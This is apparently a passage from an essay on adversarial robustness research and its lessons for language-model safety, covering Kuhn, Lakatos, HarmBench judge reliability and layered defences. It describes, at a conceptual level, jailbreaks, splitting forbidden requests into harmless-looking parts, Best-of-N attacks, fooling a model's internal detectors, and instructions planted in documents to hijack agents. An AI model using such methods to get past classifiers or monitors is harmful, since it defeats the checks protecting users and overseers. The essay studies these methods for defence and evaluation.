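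The research on defences could be called a benchmark competition, a more modest description than Kuhn's categories offer. This fits the years after 2020 quite well, when researchers raised one number by a few points, largely with more data and larger networks. Refining a number is compatible with normal science, and Kuhn cites a review of some two dozen measurements of the gravitational constant between 1741 and 1901. But Newton's theory guaranteed a stable value to find, whereas no theory specifies what score defences should reach. (Bartoldson and colleagues extrapolated their 90% ceiling from experiments.) Calling the research a competition also leaves out many of its most influential results. The attacks that broke defences lowered scores, and neither the proof behind randomized smoothing nor the experiments of Ilyas and colleagues set a record for CIFAR-10.

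Goodfellow's description of the problem as a toy model is easier to reconcile with Kuhn's account of normal science. Physics students learn from toy models such as the frictionless inclined plane because they can solve them completely and then use the same method on harder problems. Attackers learned from the norm ball in this way, and their gradient methods spread to many other settings. It helped defenders less, because they never fully solved the toy problem and their partial solutions often failed under other kinds of changes to the input.

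Imre Lakatos, who co-edited a 1970 volume of responses to Kuhn, offered a harsher category, the degenerating research programme. In his account, a research programme has a hard core of assumptions that its members won't give up, surrounded by other assumptions that they adjust to protect it. The programme is progressive as long as the adjustments lead to predictions of new facts and some of those predictions come true. It is degenerating if the adjustments only explain away known failures.

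Whether norm-bounded research was degenerating depends on what one takes its hard core to be. Suppose it was the idea that adversarial examples come from something systematic in how networks learn. When problems emerged with the linear explanation, researchers replaced it with one about non-robust features. The new explanation implied that a network trained on pictures with apparently wrong labels would learn to classify ordinary pictures, which hardly anyone would otherwise have expected. Experiments confirmed this, which counts as progress by Lakatos's standard.

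If the hard core was instead the hope that robustness in a small ball would lead to robustness in general, then a network trained against one norm should have done well against others, and against natural changes such as fog, but often it didn't. Researchers responded by adding the successful attacks to training, which fixed a known weakness but predicted little about the next one. By 2020 this part of the work looked largely degenerating. It did have some successes that nobody had designed it to produce, such as better resistance to heavy noise, and later the finding that training on perturbed embeddings helps language models resist attacks written in ordinary text.

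Lakatos allowed that a degenerating programme can recover, so calling this one degenerating would not prove that researchers should have stopped. The label also applies only to those who hoped that robustness inside the norm ball would carry over to other conditions. Researchers who reported higher robust accuracy and claimed nothing beyond the ball made no prediction about those conditions, so they had nothing to explain away when defences failed there.

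## Should safety researchers define bounded problems of this kind again?

Some of the people who broke image defences want language-model researchers to return to small, exactly stated problems. Rando and colleagues see at least two good reasons to write a paper on adversarial machine learning: to expose a weakness in a real system, or to advance scientific understanding. They want authors to state their reason and reviewers to judge the paper by it. A paper about security can tackle a vague problem if the danger is clear and immediate. For instance, showing that people can get harmful instructions out of a chatbot is useful even if nobody can measure "harmful" exactly. A paper meant to advance understanding should choose a formal sub-problem, as earlier papers did with the norm ball, so that others can measure progress and build on the work.

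This rule would have helped in 2018, when some researchers presented work on the norm ball as a way to improve security and others presented it as basic research. The first group would have had to name an attacker, and the second would have had to explain what they learned about networks from a higher score.

Rando and colleagues add that researchers who can't make progress on carefully scoped problems have little hope with vaguer ones. This only follows if solving the vague problem requires solving the scoped one. Facebook blocks large-scale spam attacks with several layers of filters, although nobody has solved the norm-ball problem. In the 2022 slides, Carlini, a co-author of the paper, had instead asked for more work on systems in actual use. Carlini separated general robustness, worst-case robustness and robustness to practical attacks, and saw a chance of success with the last.

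Schwinn and colleagues focus more on measurement. They think researchers spent a decade chasing target scores while neglecting standardised tests, and so produced defences that only seemed to work. They recommend simpler datasets, leaderboards, and proxy objectives, which are measurable stand-ins for the harm people care about. They promised a retrospective after a year or more, but none seems to have appeared by early December 2026.

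Members of the same group have also worked on the tests themselves. In *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues (2025) argue that small datasets, inconsistent methods and unreliable judging sometimes make a fair comparison impossible. *AdversariaLLM* (2025) describes a software toolbox with a single interface for twelve attacks and thirteen judges. Its designers found no natural equivalent of epsilon for text, so they measure how many queries, how much running time and how many arithmetic operations an attack uses. They measure finding a prompt separately from generating many replies to it.

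A limit on cost is closer to the 2004 spam model, which assigned a cost to every change, than to the norm ball. It describes real attackers better because they have limited time and money, though the toolbox doesn't count hours of human work. But a shared test only helps if researchers adopt it. *AdversariaLLM* reports that earlier frameworks had limited uptake and that researchers often wrote their own code for each new paper.

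### The case for facing the whole problem

Rando and colleagues also report the opposite view, that the research looks messier because people are at last working on real security. Researchers could easily invent toy problems for language models, such as jailbreaks limited to adding a fixed-length prefix. They have mostly chosen not to, because real users can type anything. On this view, artificial limits would be a step back.

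Some researchers think that jailbreaks are the easier problem, because a chatbot only has to withhold certain content, whatever the context. Rando and colleagues reply that an attacker can split a forbidden request into harmless-looking questions and combine the answers, so each answer may be acceptable even though the full set is not.

A better reply is that researchers need a way to tell whether a defence has worked. Asked in *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning* whether text will be easier to defend than images, Carlini thinks it might be, because there are far fewer possible texts than images, but doubts that anyone could confirm it. Carlini could tell within two days whether an image defence worked, but doesn't think anyone could do the same for a language model.

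OpenAI's results with its automated attacker, GPT-Red, weaken this reply because they show that researchers can make progress without a norm ball. But GPT-Red's training also had bounds, such as a limit on where it could write, which was based on what a real attacker could reach. People on both sides of the dispute could accept a problem bounded in this way.

### Is it enough to make failures rare?

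Companies already rely on another approach, which is to accept that models make mistakes and surround them with safeguards. Cakar, a Harvard student who wrote up a guest lecture by Carlini, describes a system Anthropic uses in which one classifier checks what the user sends and another checks the model's replies. A couple of thousand people tried to get past it, and only a few succeeded with the most dangerous requests. Carlini called the system a patch but pointed out that the world largely relies on patches.

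Suppose three safeguards each miss one attack in ten. If their misses are unrelated, one attack in a thousand gets past all three, but if all three miss the same attacks, one in ten gets through. Even at one in a thousand, an attacker who keeps trying will succeed after about a thousand attempts on average, unless somebody notices and blocks the account.

Rando and colleagues grant that such systems protect users. But they object that outsiders can't test a complicated system whose workings the company keeps secret, and that keeping researchers out has led to serious security failures in the past. They also see much more progress in making the average attack fail than in making the worst one fail.

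In *The Adversarial Mind*, a February 2025 interview on the podcast The Cognitive Revolution, Carlini was more favourable to layered defences. Carlini's median prediction was that models would stay roughly as vulnerable as they were, so engineers would have to build systems that tolerate the models' errors. Companies do this with people when they require a second programmer to approve each code change. For an AI agent that fills in web forms, a separate program can block typing into password boxes regardless of what the model writes. However, the program won't recognise a password box built in an unusual way, and every such restriction makes the agent less useful.

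The interviewer, Nathan Labenz, described an experiment in which researchers tried to make a model write database queries without setting off the model's internal detectors. They could fool a single detector with very little effect on the queries, but when they fooled detectors at every layer, the queries were poor. This matters for the most dangerous requests, because an attacker needs a reply that is both forbidden and good enough to use. Carlini still worried that somebody might find a new kind of attack that gets past every layer at once, and would prefer a defence that works for a known reason.

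### Can alignment researchers avoid adversarial examples?

In *Some Lessons from Adversarial Machine Learning*, Carlini advised alignment researchers to avoid any problem that is "a strict superset of the adversarial example problem". A problem is a superset in this sense if solving it requires solving the adversarial example problem too. One example is building a chatbot that no prompt can turn harmful. Preventing an agent from sending money without its user's approval doesn't require solving adversarial examples, because a program outside the model can enforce the rule.

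Cakar describes a design for AI agents that follows this advice. One model reads documents that may contain planted instructions but has no permission to act, while another can act but never sees the documents. If a document contains an instruction to email the user's bank details to a stranger, the instruction reaches only the model that can't send email, so the design works even if that model is easy to fool.

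Bounded problems are harder to define for oversight. FAR.AI argued that a system in training will exploit errors in the model that scores it, and no simple program can replace that model when the task is to judge a research plan. *Arguments for robustness in AI alignment* adds that attackers may use jailbreaks to run their own code on someone else's computer, that AI systems may have to work among others that exploit their weaknesses, and that attacks will probably keep transferring between models because developers have few internet-sized collections of text to train on.

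Carlini also gave the alignment researchers a reason to study attacks even if they aren't worried about attackers. If someone can't make a model deceive its user even by trying, the model is very unlikely to do so by chance. But a model that an expert can break may still behave well in ordinary use. So a safety problem includes the adversarial example problem only if something is searching for the model's errors. A malicious user does this, and so does training against a reward model.

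Carlini's advice is therefore practical for limits on what an agent may do and for oversight tools that nobody trains against. Developers who train against a reward model can't follow this advice completely. They can weaken the search by limiting how far training changes the main system, but then they lose some of the improvement training was meant to bring.

### Why did cryptographers get a lasting standard?

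Cryptographers also spent years breaking one another's designs, and they ended up with the Advanced Encryption Standard, or AES. AES is a symmetric cipher, so the same key encrypts and decrypts a message. In the 2022 slides, Carlini called it "basically perfect" and contrasted it with image defences.

AES has no general proof of security, so a proof is not what distinguishes it from defences against adversarial examples. Its designers can prove only that particular known attacks won't work against it. As Carlini explained on The Cognitive Revolution, designers started from general principles, watched others break their ciphers, and changed whatever had failed, until after about twenty years they had AES. Carlini thought machine-learning researchers might get a robust model in the same way, without ever understanding why it worked, but was sceptical.

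One reason for doubt is that a model has to be useful first, whereas a cipher only has to be secure. Cryptographers can build a cipher from simple parts they understand and strengthen it by repeating the same mixing steps. An image classifier has to reproduce the labels that people give to photographs, and on CIFAR-10, making classifiers more robust has usually lowered their accuracy on unperturbed images.

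The two fields also have very different standards for success. Carlini (2021), in *Adversarially (non-)Robust Machine Learning*, adapted a comparison by the computer scientist David Evans. The table shows the approximate attack success rates below which people in each field call a system secure and above which they call it broken.

| Field | Secure | Broken |
|---|---|---|
| Cryptography | 2⁻¹²⁸ | 2⁻¹²⁷ |
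| Computer systems | 2⁻³² (about 1 in 4 billion) | 2⁻²⁰ (about 1 in a million) |
| Machine learning | 2⁻¹ (1 in 2) | 2⁰ (always) |

An attacker who tries every 128-bit key needs up to 2¹²⁸ attempts, which would take about 10¹⁹ years at a trillion attempts per second. If someone found a method that took half as long, it would still be too slow to use, but cryptographers would start to think about a replacement. This lets them respond to a weakness long before criminals can use it. Image researchers have no such margin, because the model that held the CIFAR-10 record in 2024 mislabels about a quarter of attacked pictures, which puts it near 2⁻² in this table.

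Carlini also compared the field to cryptography before Claude Shannon, who gave secrecy a mathematical definition in the 1940s. Later cryptographers refined that definition for attackers with limited computing power, and could then agree on what it meant to break a cipher. The norm ball is just as exact, but it doesn't match what people want from a classifier. Unlike a cipher, a classifier also has to cope with things like fog and unfamiliar cameras.

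Trust in cryptography can also be misplaced. Anthropic and OpenAI (2026) announced in December that they had separately found mathematical weaknesses in some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They didn't name the algorithms, so it isn't publicly known whether AES is among them. No one had publicly reported these weaknesses before, despite years of attempts to break the systems. A cipher that has survived such attempts is much better tested than any image defence, but its survival is still weaker evidence of security than a proof.

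### Keeping several definitions open

Adam Shimi, an alignment researcher, doesn't want the field to settle on a single problem. Shimi describes the goal of alignment as making AIs well-behaved and divides the research into three kinds of work. Some people decide what "AIs" and "well-behaved" should mean, some work out what those definitions imply, and others try to solve the problem that a pair of definitions creates. A group can have a paradigm for any of these tasks, as long as other groups are free to use different definitions.

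Shimi gives two reasons against a single paradigm. If alignment researchers built one around a basic concept such as agency, they might need decades to get the concept right, and powerful AI could arrive first. If they fixed the definitions now and worked only on solutions, they would commit to those definitions before anyone knew enough, stop valuing work on them, and make progress without knowing what it was progress towards.

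Research on the norm ball fits Shimi's scheme well. "AIs" meant image classifiers, and "well-behaved" meant that the label stayed the same throughout the ball. Tramèr and colleagues were working out what this definition implied when they altered digits within the ball until people read them differently. Their result counts as progress in the scheme because it is a reason to change the definition, though someone who only wants higher robust accuracy can treat it as a side issue.

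One of Shimi's readers objected that fields can be more or less paradigmatic, and that a structure with room for many paradigms is itself a mild attempt to give alignment one. Shimi largely agreed. The same reader asked what anyone should do differently as a result. A second reader didn't know of anyone pushing for a single paradigm soon, as opposed to complaining that the lack of one was confusing. Shimi had encountered that position only in private conversations. The second reader also feared that researchers would fill their posts with boilerplate if they had to spell out their assumptions every time.

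Shimi's scheme also lacks a rule for abandoning a definition. Researchers following the scheme could still have written thousands of papers on the norm ball as one of several accepted definitions. Keeping other definitions open protects a field from committing entirely to one problem, but a group working on a bad problem also needs a way to discover that the problem is bad.

### Testing the criteria on HarmBench

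These proposals imply four questions that researchers could answer before many of them adopt a bounded problem: what the problem is for, how they would notice if gains failed to carry over to other conditions, whether the score measures what it is supposed to, and what result would make them stop working on it. HarmBench, a well-established collection of harmful requests for testing language models, illustrates how these questions apply in practice.

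Researchers use HarmBench's test set of 400 requests to compare attacks and defences. The set could serve either of the purposes that Rando and colleagues accept, but each needs a different score. Security researchers need to know whether a reply would actually help a criminal, while those studying why models stop refusing only need to know whether the model complied. For *A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026), Schwinn's group had people label replies to 100 of the requests. They counted a reply as harmful if the model complied, even if its instructions wouldn't have worked. Their labels therefore suit a study of refusals but would overstate the danger to the public.

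The scores themselves are in doubt. People labelled 6,642 replies from four open models under five different attacks. On a balanced sample of these, four automated judges, including HarmBench's own, agreed with people only slightly more often than chance. The test was hard because people labelled only replies that another judge had already marked as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which are easy to classify. But errors on replies marked as harmful matter most, because those are the replies counted in an attack's reported success rate.

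*A Coin Flip for Safety* proposes multiplying the reported success rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of replies it marks as harmful that really are. If a judge marks 80% of attacks as successful and its precision is 50%, the corrected rate is 40%.

Attacks that make many attempts benefit most from a judge's mistakes. One of the five attacks, Best-of-N, tries up to 10,000 slightly altered versions of a request and needs only one success. Suppose the judge wrongly marks one in a thousand harmless replies as harmful, and its mistakes are independent. It will almost certainly make at least one such mistake in 10,000 replies, so the attack could score nearly 100% against a model that never complied. Extra attempts don't cause this problem on CIFAR-10, provided every picture in the ball keeps its true label.

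Small differences in software matter too. *AdversariaLLM* corrected how its code split text into tokens and handled the markers around it. On some models, this raised an attack's success rate by up to 28%, although the model, requests and attack were unchanged.

Schwinn's group also released ReliableBench, a selection of requests that judges classify more consistently. It should give more trustworthy scores, but, like the norm ball, it favours what is easy to measure. For example, judges may find explicit violence easier to recognise than subtle propaganda, and a defence that works on one may not work on the other. Rando and colleagues point to a different solution in AgentDojo, a benchmark for prompt injection. It can measure directly whether an agent took an unauthorised action, such as sending an email, so it doesn't need a judge. However, adding new tasks takes a lot of work, and the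 agent's surroundings are simulated.

Researchers could test whether gains on HarmBench carry over by hiding some kinds of attack and request from the people who build a defence. Using another set of requests, Hu and colleagues found that a fifth attack got past models that had mostly resisted four others. The test should also include harmless requests, to catch models that refuse too much. HarmBench doesn't cover excessive refusals, according to *AdversariaLLM*.

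Bounded problems need a stopping condition because, as Carlini complained, nine thousand papers had brought little progress. Researchers could agree to stop ranking defences when the differences between the best ones are smaller than the error in the score. By that standard, HarmBench with automated judges is already unsuitable for ranking close competitors, since a judge with a precision of 50% can double an attack's apparent success rate. Researchers can still use it to distinguish a model that nearly always complies from one that rarely does. They could also agree on a date to check whether gains on HarmBench carry over to hidden attacks. If defences had improved on the benchmark by then but hidden attacks still succeeded as often as before, they would replace it.
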